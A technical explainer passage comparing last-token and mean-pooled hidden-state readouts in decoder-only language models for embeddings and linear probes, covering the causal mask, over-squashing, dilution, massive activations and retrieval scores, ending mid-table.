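# Last-token and mean-pooled readouts in decoder-only language models

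## What are the two readouts, and why does only the final position see the whole input?

A language model is a neural network that estimates which token comes next in a text. Tokens are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Mistral-7B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer replaces every vector with a new one that also includes information from other tokens in the text. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. A text of 200 tokens therefore has 200 hidden states at each layer, and the architecture does not designate any one of them to represent the whole text.

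Most current language models are decoder-only, which means they keep only the decoder from the original Transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation, with an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation one token at a time.

Text embeddings and probes both need a readout, a rule that turns a text's many hidden states into one vector or score. A text embedding is a single vector for a whole text, which a search engine can compare with the vectors of millions of documents. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on the hidden states of a frozen model (one whose weights stay fixed) to test whether those states encode a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful.

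Write $h_1, \dots, h_n$ for the hidden states of a text of $n$ tokens at some chosen layer. The last-token readout keeps the final one and drops the rest:

$$v_{\text{last}} = h_n$$

Mean pooling averages them all:

$$v_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

Muennighoff (2022), in *SGPT*, proposed a compromise, the position-weighted mean, in which a token's weight grows with its position:

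$$v_{\text{weighted}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1+2+\dots+n}$$

In a text of four tokens, plain mean pooling gives each token a weight of 0.25, the position-weighted mean uses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the last-token readout uses 0, 0, 0 and 1. All three are weighted averages, and they differ only in how much weight they give to later tokens. Muennighoff gives later tokens more weight because, in a decoder, only the last token has attended to all the others.

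### The causal mask

Attention is the step in which a layer moves information between tokens. For the token at position $i$, the layer computes a score against the token at each position $j$, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (the softmax function), and uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. In an encoder such as BERT, attention is bidirectional, meaning that every token can attend to every other. A decoder adds a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implemented the mask by setting each forbidden score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero.

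Take the text "The verdict was guilty" and suppose that each word is one token. If a layer happened to score all permitted tokens equally, its attention weights would be these:

| Position | The | verdict | was | guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 The | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 verdict | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 was | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 guilty | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A real model has other numbers below and on the diagonal, but the zeros above it are fixed. Only the bottom row has none.

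The mask exists because, during training, the model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once. If position 3 could attend to position 4, the model could copy the token there instead of predicting it.

Adding layers does not get around the mask. Information cannot pass from "guilty" to "was" in one layer and then from "was" to "The" in the next. A short induction over layers proves that, at every layer, the hidden state at position $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$.

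Before the first layer, the vector at position $i$ comes from the token at position $i$ and, in some models, from the number $i$ itself. The claim holds there. Now suppose that it holds at layer $\ell$. At the next layer, attention at position $i$ combines the layer-$\ell$ states at positions $j \le i$ and no others:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V h_j^{(\ell)}$$

Here $W_V$ is the learned matrix that produces the value vectors. The weights $a_{ij}$ depend on the same states, because the softmax at position $i$ runs only over the permitted positions. By assumption, each $h_j^{(\ell)}$ in the sum depends only on tokens 1 to $j$, and since $j \le i$, none depends on a token after $i$. The layer's other operations (the feed-forward network, the normalisation and the addition of the old state to the new one) act on each position separately, so they add no information from other positions.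 The claim therefore holds at layer $\ell+1$ and, by induction, at every layer.

However many layers the model has, information can move only from a position to itself or to a later one. In a text of $n$ tokens, only the state at position $n$ can therefore depend on the whole text, and an average over all positions is mostly an average of states that the model computed from part of it.

### Two texts with the same beginning

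If two texts share their first $k$ tokens, the induction has an exact consequence: their hidden states at those $k$ positions are identical, at every layer, whatever comes afterwards. Call the sum of the shared states $P$. For texts of length $n$ and $m$ the two means are

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(P + \sum_{i=k+1}^{n} h_i\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{m}\Big(P + \sum_{i=k+1}^{m} h'_i\Big)$$

The shared part contributes the same vector to both means if the texts are equally long, and otherwise a vector in the same direction with a slightly different magnitude. The final states have no such shared part, so they can differ freely.

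The sentences "The verdict was guilty" and "The verdict was innocent" have identical states at "The", "verdict" and "was", though a reader would consider the verdicts different. Their mean-pooled vectors differ by $(h_4 - h'_4)/4$, a quarter of the difference between the final states. Their position-weighted means differ by two fifths of that difference.

How much this matters depends on how one compares the vectors, and the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

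$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. This example uses made-up two-dimensional states to keep the arithmetic easy. Every shared state is (1, 0), and the final state is (0, 1) for "guilty" and (0, −1) for "innocent". The table gives the cosine similarity of the two sentences under each readout, then that of two 20-token texts that differ only in the last token.

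| Readout | 4 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token | −1 | −1 |
| Position-weighted mean | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Mean pooling | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The last-token figures are this good because the example assumes that the two words' states are at opposite extremes, and no real model would separate them so neatly. The figures for the averages depend less on this assumption, because one different token at the end of a long text moves the mean very little, however far apart the final states are, unless its state is much larger than the others.

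Two inputs have equal states over a shared beginning, but not necessarily over a shared ending. "Guilty was the verdict" and "Innocent was the verdict" differ at the first word, so all their states can differ, including those at the three words they share.

*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) has a more natural example. "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" starts with the same three words as a sentence in which she loves summer for the warm evenings. A paraphrase of the first sentence starts differently, with "Summer is her favorite". Any readout that draws on the first half of these sentences will overestimate how similar the first two are. Springer and colleagues measured this effect.

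The same identity affects probes. A researcher may want a probe that separates true answers from false ones in TruthfulQA, a set of questions with both kinds of answer. A question followed by a true answer and the same question followed by a false one share the question as a prefix. Averaging over the question's tokens would add the same vectors to both sides, which wouldn't help the probe separate them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) avoids this by pooling only the tokens that carry the concept, which are the answer in TruthfulQA and the whole text in a set of reviews labelled for sentiment.

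### Access is not encoding

The causal mask allows the final state to depend on every token, but what the state holds, and in what form, depends on training. The mask therefore does not establish that the last token "captures all the information of the sequence", as Tang and Yang (2024) write in *Pooling and Attention*. They base this claim on the fact that models learn to predict the next word.

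Decoder-only models are trained to predict the next token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) defines a decoder's output as a function only of the last position's state at the top layer, so that state has to contain whatever the prediction requires. After "The verdict was guilty" the next token might be "of", "on" or a full stop, and after "The verdict was innocent" a full stop is also likely. The two sentences have opposite meanings but rather similar continuations, so the training objective gives no direct reason to place their final states far apart. Later positions also attend to states in the lower layers, so training favours information in those states that helps predict later tokens. Neither use is the same as summarising the sequence. *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that decoder-only models are not explicitly trained to capture a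 whole sequence.

Tang and Yang are still right in one sense, because the final state does in principle identify the entire text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost surely have different last-token states. The theorem covers models with smooth components and randomly initialised weights, after any finite number of ordinary training steps. Some weights do give two texts the same state, but they form a set of measure zero, and training does not move a model into it. The team also looked for such collisions in six language models, over billions of comparisons, and found none.

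In practice that guarantee is weak. An embedding has to place texts with similar meanings close together, and a linear probe needs its property to lie along a single direction, but having distinct states doesn't guarantee either. File checksums, for example, almost always differ between files, yet nobody can tell from two checksums whether the files are about the same subject. Nikolaou and colleagues do recover exact texts from hidden states, but their algorithm uses the states at all positions. It starts at the first token, tries candidates until one reproduces the observed state, and then moves on to the second token with the first already known. They leave efficient recovery from the final state alone to future work.

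*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) takes the practical view that single states contain context from earlier tokens in compressed and filtered form, and that pooling recovers signal that no single position retains. Taken literally, the claim about pooling conflicts with the injectivity theorem, because if the final state determines the text, it also determines every other hidden state. The claim is plausible if "retains" means "retains in a form that a small classifier can use", which is the sense that matters when choosing a readout. The mask determines which tokens can influence a state, but only experiments can show how much information about those tokens a cosine or a linear probe can recover.

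### Which token is the last one

In the formula $v = h_n$, the token at position $n$ depends on how the researcher prepared the text. It may be the final word, or a fragment of it if the vocabulary splits that word. In ordinary prose it is more often punctuation. In *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the state at the closing full stop, question mark or exclamation mark to represent the whole sentence, reasoning that such tokens attend heavily to the words before them.

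Many embedding models append an end-of-sequence (EOS) token and read the state at that position. Tang and Yang name OpenAI's cpt-text and E5-mistral-7b-instruct as examples. Springer and colleagues also append an EOS token when they fine-tune a model, and they train the token's input vector.

For chat models, software wraps each message in a template with markers that show where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins, so "the last token" of a user's request can mean the request's last word or the last template marker after it.

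These choices give the final position different starting points. If the text ends in an ordinary word, the final position starts from that word's vector, and the word may still strongly affect the state at the last layer. If every text ends in the same EOS token or template marker, the final position starts from the same vector each time, so any differences between texts there must come through attention (apart from a trace of the text's length, in models that encode position directly). The readout then no longer depends directly on which word came last, but attention may still not have gathered the right information.

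Researchers who use mean pooling also have to choose which tokens to average. When BehnamGhader and colleagues put a task instruction before a query, they leave the instruction's tokens out of the mean. The instruction still affects the result because the query's tokens can attend to it. For probes, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) defines both readouts relative to a "detection mask", the set of tokens chosen for scoring. Its last-token readout uses the last token in that set, which may not be the last token in the text.

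A programming error can also make the code read the wrong position. Models process texts in batches, and a batch is a rectangular table, so software fills out the shorter texts with padding tokens, on the right or on the left depending on the settings. Suppose a batch holds one text of four tokens and one of two. With right padding, the second row is token, token, pad, pad, and code that takes the last column picks up a padding token. With left padding, the row is pad, pad, token, token, and the last column is correct. But code that counts the real tokens and goes to that column from the left lands on column 2, which is padding. With a three-token text, it would land on the text's second token instead of its last.

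None of these cases causes a crash, because a padding position has a hidden state with the right dimensions and plausible values. The only symptom may be a disappointing result. To avoid the error, FlagEmbedding, a code library for embedding models, checks whether the last column contains a real token in every row. If it does, the library takes the last column. Otherwise, it counts the real tokens in each row and uses that count to find the last one. Mean pooling code must also exclude padding from both the sum and the count. By default, FlagEmbedding cuts queries and passages off at 512 tokens, so in a longer text the last token is the one at the cutoff.

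### Averaging scores and averaging states

Descriptions of mean-pooled probes come in two versions. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a mean probe that averages the hidden states and scores the result. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines one that scores every token and averages the scores. For a linear probe with weight vector $w$ and constant $b$ these are the same thing:

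$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\Big) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(w \cdot h_i + b\right)$$

The step uses only the fact that a dot product distributes over a sum, and it also works for the position-weighted mean because those weights add up to 1 too. The second version is useful in practice because it gives a score for each token, and these scores can be drawn as a heatmap over the text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* makes use of this advantage.

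The equality fails when a non-linear step comes before the averaging. For example, if three tokens have scores of 6, −2 and −2, their average is 0.67, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.66. Converting each score into a probability before averaging gives 0.41, which is below one half. Taking the maximum instead of the mean gives yet another rule, which has no equivalent that uses averaged states.

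The equality also concerns one fixed $w$. A probe fitted on final states will generally have a different $w$ from one fitted on averages, and moving a probe from one readout to the other is risky. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, directions fitted at the last token did worse in every comparison when the score was the maximum over all tokens. As the paper points out, this shows a failure of transfer. A direction fitted on all tokens might still do well, but the paper did not fit one.

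### How researchers score a readout

The common measure for probes is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the harmful request scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes readouts easy to compare, but a probe with a high AUROC can still raise far too many false alarms if its threshold is badly chosen.

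nDCG@10 measures how early relevant documents appear in the first ten search results. It divides the relevance of the document at each rank $r$ by $\log_2(r+1)$, adds up these values, and divides the sum by the highest total that any ordering could give. With a single relevant document, the score is 1 if that document comes first, 0.5 if it comes third and 0 if it comes eleventh. Muennighoff reports nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 1 and Ding and colleagues from 0 to 100, so 0.46 in one paper and 46 in the other are the same score.

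The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is a collection of many such tests. Its English part, as used by Springer and colleagues and by BehnamGhader and colleagues, has 56 datasets in seven categories: retrieval, reranking, clustering, pair classification, classification, sentence similarity and summarisation. The main score is an average over datasets with different measures, and 15 of the 56 are retrieval datasets. A readout can therefore improve the average while doing worse on the task that matters for a particular use. BehnamGhader and colleagues report that a full run for Mistral-7B takes more than 40 hours on eight A100 processors, and they compare pooling methods on a subset of 15 tasks. Springer and colleagues also use a subset for models without fine-tuning. Averages over different subsets are not comparable with each other or with the full benchmark, even when all are called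 MTEB.

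## What does each readout lose?

Either readout can lose most of a text's content, even though the final hidden state can depend on every token and the mean includes a state for every token. One way to compare the losses is to change one token's input vector slightly and measure how far the readout's vector moves. That distance, divided by the size of the change, is the readout's sensitivity to the token.

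### The mixing matrix

Ding and colleagues derive limits on this sensitivity from a mixing matrix $A$, whose entry $A_{j,i}$ is the share of token $i$ in the final state at position $j$. Each row sums to 1, and the causal mask makes every entry above the diagonal zero.

The matrix comes from what each layer does. A layer adds its attention average to the old state instead of replacing the state, an arrangement known as a residual connection. Part of each state therefore stays where it was, and the rest comes from the permitted positions. If $\Lambda$ is the table of a layer's attention weights and $I$ is the identity matrix, in which each token keeps only itself, the layer mixes tokens by

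$$M = (1-a)\,I + a\,\Lambda$$

The number $a$ is attention's share of the mixture. In the proof, $a = 1/(1+\beta)$, where the normalisation before attention can stretch a small change by a factor of at most $1/\beta$. When $\beta = 1$, the old state and the attention average have equal weight. Multiplying the matrices of all $L$ layers gives $A$.

The theorem gives two bounds for each input position $i$:

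$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i}\right\| \le K_L\,A_{n,i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left\|\frac{\partial \bar y}{\partial v_i}\right\| \le K_L\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{j,i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the token's input vector, $y_n$ is the final state after the model's last normalisation, $\bar y$ is the mean of all such states, and $K_L$ is a constant shared by both readouts. The last-token bound depends on a single entry in the bottom row of $A$, while the mean-pooling bound depends on the average of column $i$.

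The table below gives each token's weight in each readout, assuming one layer, four tokens and uniform causal attention, as in the attention table for "The verdict was guilty". The weights illustrate the formulas and were not measured in any model.

| Attention share | Readout | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | Last-token | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a = 1 | Mean pooling | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
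| a = 1 | Position-weighted mean | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| a = 0.5 | Last-token | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| a = 0.5 | Mean pooling | 0.385 | 0.260 | 0.198 | 0.156 |
| a = 0.5 | Position-weighted mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a residual connection ($a = 1$), the last token's state weights all four tokens equally, while mean pooling gives more than half the weight to token 1. Averaging the states equally doesn't weight the tokens equally, because token 1 contributes to all four states and token 4 to only one. With the residual connection, the last token has a weight of 0.625 in its own state. The mean also becomes more even, though token 1 still has about two and a half times the weight of token 4.

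The position-weighted mean gives every token equal weight at $a = 0.5$, because its heavier weights on later states offset the early tokens' presence in more states. With one uniform layer, this holds for a text of any length. It doesn't hold for other values of $a$, so the result explains why Muennighoff's weights are a sensible choice but doesn't show that they weight tokens equally in a trained model.

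### What the bounds prove

An upper bound on sensitivity is informative when it is small. If $K_L A_{n,i}$ is 0.001, the last-token readout must be nearly insensitive to small changes in token $i$, but a bound of 1,000 allows any sensitivity from 0 to 1,000. The theorem alone therefore can't establish which readout is more sensitive, even if the bound for mean pooling is larger.

The constant $K_L$ makes the bounds very loose in deep models because it is a product with one factor per layer. If every quantity in the proof equals 1, each factor is 4, and $K_L$ is about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for 32 layers.

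The proof also assumes that the attention weights stay constant when the input changes. In a real model, replacing "guilty" with "innocent" can change which tokens later positions attend to, which might let the final position pick out the word that matters. For mean pooling, the proof sums the sizes of the changes in all the states, although changes in opposite directions would cancel in the actual average.

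Ding and colleagues also argue that depth favours the mean. They write that a single entry $A_{n,i}$ can shrink rapidly as layers are added, while the column total does not have the same guaranteed decay. They cite a limiting case from *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024). If every layer has the same attention weights, and under some further assumptions, each row of $A$ approaches (1, 0, …, 0) as the number of layers grows without limit, so in the limit the final state depends only on the first token.

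This case doesn't support the argument. If every row becomes (1, 0, …, 0), every column after the first fills with zeros, and the mean loses the same tokens as the final state. Repeating the uniform layer from the example, with $a = 0.5$, shows the two readouts on their way there:

| Layers | Readout | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Last-token | 0.491 | 0.222 | 0.135 | 0.153 |
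| 4 | Mean pooling | 0.685 | 0.194 | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| 16 | Last-token | 0.974 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 16 | Mean pooling | 0.986 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Mean pooling is slightly worse at both depths. Averaging all positions equally is the same as adding one more layer of uniform attention, without a residual connection, and reading the final position. Here, that only moves the weights further towards token 1.

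Local attention has the opposite effect. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the model has 32 layers, and each token attends equally to itself and the token before it. Information then moves at most one position per layer, so nothing from tokens 1 to 67 can reach position 100. The last-token readout has zero sensitivity to those tokens, and in this case the theorem does prove it. The average of the column is exactly 0.01 for each of tokens 2 to 67. The case for the mean is therefore strong if attention is mostly local and weak if it spreads evenly. Trained models have attention heads of both kinds, and scores on long inputs are better evidence than the bounds.

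### Over-squashing at the final token

The idea of over-squashing comes from graph neural networks, which pass information along the links between nodes. As *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes it, the number of nodes that feed into one node can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but the node's vector stays the same size, so some of the information is distorted or lost as more is compressed into it. A decoder is such a graph, with tokens as nodes and links that run only from earlier to later positions, and its last-token readout is the same size for a text of ten tokens as for one of ten thousand.

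Barbero and colleagues applied this analysis to decoder-only models, and Ding and colleagues adapted their last-token bound from it. The bound sums the weights of all routes by which a token's information can reach the final position. At each layer, information either stays in place or moves to a later position. With five tokens and three layers, 15 routes lead from the first token to the fifth position, three lead from the fourth token, and only one leads from the fifth, because its information has to stay in place at every layer. Earlier tokens therefore have more routes, but the routes have very different weights, so the number of routes alone doesn't determine which token most influences the final position.

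The paper's first experiments tested copying. The team asked Gemini 1.5 for the last element of a string of ones that ended in a zero, and for the first element of a string of ones that began with a zero. The model found the first element much more easily. When asked for the last element, it began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 elements. A hint that the answer was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably, and so did replacing the run of ones with alternating ones and zeros. The loss therefore depends on the prompt and the surrounding tokens as well as on position. These experiments test the model's answers, so they are indirect evidence about its hidden states.

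Barbero and colleagues provide more direct evidence with what they call representational collapse. They prove that repeating a text's final token once more changes the final state by an amount that shrinks toward zero as the text grows, provided that the influence of positional information fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, they found that the difference between the final states of two such strings of ones was near the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50. Varying the digits delayed the collapse, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

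This is compatible with the theorem that different texts almost surely have different final states. The theorem applies to exact numbers, but models usually run in formats that keep only a few significant digits. A probe or search engine that uses the stored vector can't detect differences smaller than that precision.

Mean pooling does not avoid the collapse. The two texts share their first $n$ states, so the means differ by

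$$v'_{\text{mean}} - v_{\text{mean}} = \frac{h_{n+1} - v_{\text{mean}}}{n+1}$$

which also goes to zero as $n$ grows. A text that repeats one token is admittedly a peculiar input, and ordinary prose resembles the string with commas more than the unbroken run of ones. The result matters most for logs, tables of numbers and other repetitive material.

### Recency bias

Language models retrieve information better from the beginning and end of a text than from the middle, a pattern known as the U-shape. Barbero and colleagues attribute the good performance at the beginning partly to early tokens having more routes to the final state. They suggest that models do well at the end because attention learns during training to favour recent tokens, which usually matter more for predicting the next one.

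The residual connection also causes recency bias, even without training. In the four-token example, the last token contributed 0.625 of its own state even though attention was uniform. If token 4 is an appended EOS token, however, the EOS token contributes that 0.625 and the three real tokens contribute 0.125 each, so any bias towards the most recent real token must come from attention.

To test how much text near the end matters, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Causal2Vec*, appended irrelevant text to the inputs of a Mistral-7B model that they had trained for embeddings with a last-token readout. Its average score fell from 64.84 to 58.69 over 30 MTEB datasets and from 49.44 to 44.02 over six retrieval datasets. Their own model places a summary vector from a small bidirectional encoder before the text, then joins the final state at that position to the EOS state. With the same added text,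 its average fell from 65.85 to 60.95 overall and from 50.81 to 47.56 on retrieval.

The paper attributes the larger drop to recency bias, which is plausible, particularly for retrieval. But irrelevant text makes an input less representative of its subject wherever it appears, and even the model with the summary vector lost 4.9 points. Putting the same irrelevant text at the beginning would separate the effect of position from the effect of adding noise. The comparison also has no mean-pooled model, so it shows that last-token readouts are fragile but not that mean pooling would be more robust.

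### Dilution in the mean

Mean pooling has the opposite weakness. If only a few tokens carry the relevant information, averaging mixes them with many that do not.

Suppose that a probe looks for a signal of strength $s$ along one direction, and that the signal is present in $k$ of a text's $n$ hidden states. Every state also has random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ along that direction, independent from one token to the next. The mean keeps a fraction $k/n$ of the signal, and its noise shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Its signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

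$$\frac{ks/n}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{s}{\sigma}$$

A single token that carries the full signal has a ratio of $s/\sigma$. The mean does better only if $k$ exceeds $\sqrt{n}$.

For a text of 100 tokens, the threshold is 10. The next table assumes that $s = \sigma$ and that the noise is normally distributed, which gives the single token an AUROC of 0.76.

| States with the signal | Signal-to-noise ratio of the mean | AUROC of the mean |
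|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.00 |

Mean pooling is barely better than guessing when only one state is informative, but far better than reading the single token when 25 are. A property such as the language or the overall tone of a review may be visible in most states, while one wrong date in a long answer may show up in very few.

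The causal mask limits $k$, the number of states that carry the signal. If a harmful request first becomes recognisable at token 95 of 100, at most six states can carry the signal, and the mean is below the threshold however well the model understands the request. If it becomes recognisable at token 10, up to 91 states can carry it. A position-weighted mean partly solves this problem. When only the last ten of 100 states carry the signal, its signal-to-noise ratio is 1.64, compared with 1 for the plain mean, but the ratio falls to 0.09 when only the first ten carry it.

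The calculation favors the single token because it assumes that the final state has the full signal. If over-squashing leaves only a fraction $f$ of the signal in that state, the threshold falls to $f\sqrt{n}$. With $f = 0.3$ and 100 tokens, the mean does better when at least four states carry the signal.

It is also generous to the mean, because hidden states in one text are not independent. They draw on the same earlier tokens, so their noise tends to move together. If the noise of any two tokens has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the averaged noise is

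$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

and the threshold becomes

$$k > \sqrt{n\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

In a 100-token text with uncorrelated noise, the mean matches a single token with the full signal when 10 tokens carry that signal. This number rises to 33 if the noise has a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ between tokens, and to 71 at 0.5. At a correlation of 1, the mean can never beat the single token. Longer texts don't help much, because even when every token carries the signal, the mean's advantage over a single token cannot exceed a factor of $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, which is about 3.2 at a correlation of 0.1. Noise here means variation between texts. A component that is the same in every text doesn't harm a linear probe, because the probe's constant term can absorb it.

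Embeddings suffer from dilution when a text covers several subjects. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derive an exact formula for the average of $k$ sentence vectors of length 1. If $C_{\text{pair}}$ is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between pairs of sentences, the average distance from the pooled vector to its own sentences is

$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}$$

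For ten sentences with an average pairwise distance of 0.2, the pooled vector has an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with its sentences. If the pairwise distance is 0.6, the similarity falls to 0.68, and a query that matches one sentence exactly will match the document less well.

To test this on real texts, Gao and colleagues joined ten sentences from arXiv papers into one text. They ran 200 trials each with sentences from consecutive, nearby and random positions, and embedded the joined text and each sentence separately with bge-large. The more the sentences differed from one another, the further the text's vector was from theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.88. However, bge-large is a bidirectional encoder, so the result is only weak evidence of how strong the effect is in a decoder.

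A last-token readout can also dilute a text. Each row of the mixing matrix sums to 1, so a final state that gives 100 tokens equal weight dilutes them just as an average of 100 vectors does. But attention weights depend on content, so a last-token readout could give most of the weight to one important sentence, whereas mean pooling weights every state equally.

### Very large activations at the first token

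The calculations so far treat hidden states as roughly equal in size, but in many language models one or two of them are far larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found individual numbers in hidden states that were up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations occur in two of the vector's dimensions, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values stay largely constant whatever the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives a working definition in which the largest number in the state is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median, ignoring signs.

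The size and position of the effect vary between models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the length of the first token's state in GPT-2 grows from about 500 to 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports factors of hundreds or thousands and identifies the feed-forward network as the main cause. *House of Cards* (2024) finds Mistral-7B's massive activation at the first full stop instead of the usual first token, unless the text begins with the special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, in which case it appears on that token.

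The causal mask seems to be part of the explanation. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, while every later position averages several, which smooths out their differences. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers stopped a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it. That token then became an attention sink, meaning that other tokens concentrated their attention on it, as they normally do on the first token.

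*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that models use attention sinks to avoid mixing tokens too much. A head with nothing useful to add can place its attention on the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that this token's value vector is unusually small, so little content moves even though the mixing matrix gives the token a large share. Large entries in the matrix's first column can therefore overstate how much of the first word a readout contains.

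In mean pooling, one nearly constant vector can dominate the mean. Suppose that two unrelated texts of 100 tokens have the same first state, with a norm $R$ times that of any other state. Let the other 99 states in each text all point in one direction, so that they contribute as much as possible to the mean, and let the two texts' directions be orthogonal to each other and to the first state. The cosine similarity of the means, which should be close to 0 for unrelated texts, is then $R^2/(R^2+99^2)$.

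| Length of the first state relative to the others | Mean pooling | Position-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The distortion is slight at a ratio of ten, roughly that of GPT-2, but at 1,000 the unrelated texts look almost identical. The position-weighted mean is largely unaffected because it gives the first state only 1/5,050 of the total weight. If the large state were instead at the first full stop, at token 15, the position-weighted similarity would be 0.90 at a ratio of 1,000.

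High similarity between all texts can be harmless, because search depends only on how results are ranked. Gao and colleagues found that three embedding models performed comparably despite very different average distances between sentences (about 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8). But when a constant vector makes up 99% of the similarity, the differences that determine the ranking are small and more affected by rounding errors.

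The constant vector $b$ adds $w \cdot b/n$ to a probe's score on a mean-pooled vector, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the text. This term is ten times larger for a text of 20 tokens than for one of 200. If the harmful requests in a training set are longer than the harmless ones, the probe can use the term to separate them by length, which inflates its AUROC without making it better at detecting harm.

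Last-token readouts can pick up the same activations. In LLaMA2-7B, and in Mistral-7B without a BOS token, the state at the first full stop is nearly the same for every text. In a one-sentence text, that full stop is often the last token, so the readout selects this state.

How much the first token affects a mean-pooled embedding depends on the layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that massive activations appear only in intermediate layers. In Llama-2-7B, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that the norm of the first token's hidden state jumps at around layer 2. Embeddings usually come from the last layer, after a normalisation that gives all states a similar norm, so the first token should contribute about $1/n$ of the mean over $n$ tokens. Probes often use intermediate layers, where the states keep their original norms unless the researcher rescales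 them.

Rescaling every state to the same length before averaging removes most of the distortion. Leaving the large states out of the average should lose little information, because their massive activations carry hardly any about the particular text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports that setting these activations to zero inside the model badly damaged its performance, while replacing them with their average over many inputs did no significant harm.

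Simply skipping token 1 is less reliable, as Mistral-7B shows. It may become even less reliable in newer architectures that replace some of the standard attention layers with linear attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the token with the largest activation changes more often from one layer to the next in those models. Code that checks the chosen layer for hidden states with unusually large norms will find them at any token position.

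## Which readout works better in a frozen model without a special prompt?

Mean pooling works better when the test is cosine similarity or clustering. Three studies compare the two readouts in frozen decoders without a prompt that asks for a summary, and mean pooling does better for every model in all three. Its advantage depends on the task, the layer and which token counts as the last one.

### Retrieval

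Ding and colleagues used three frozen models to search seven collections of documents. They embedded the queries and documents with each model and ranked the documents by cosine similarity to each query. The table gives nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Mistral-7B, mean | Mistral-7B, last | Gemma2-9B, mean | Gemma2-9B, last | Qwen2-1.5B, mean | Qwen2-1.5B, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
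| ArguAna | 45.66 | 10.66 | 42.70 | 11.89 | 34.11 | 8.80 |
| SciFact | 42.10 | 0.35 | 49.13 | 17.55 | 27.16 | 0.01 |
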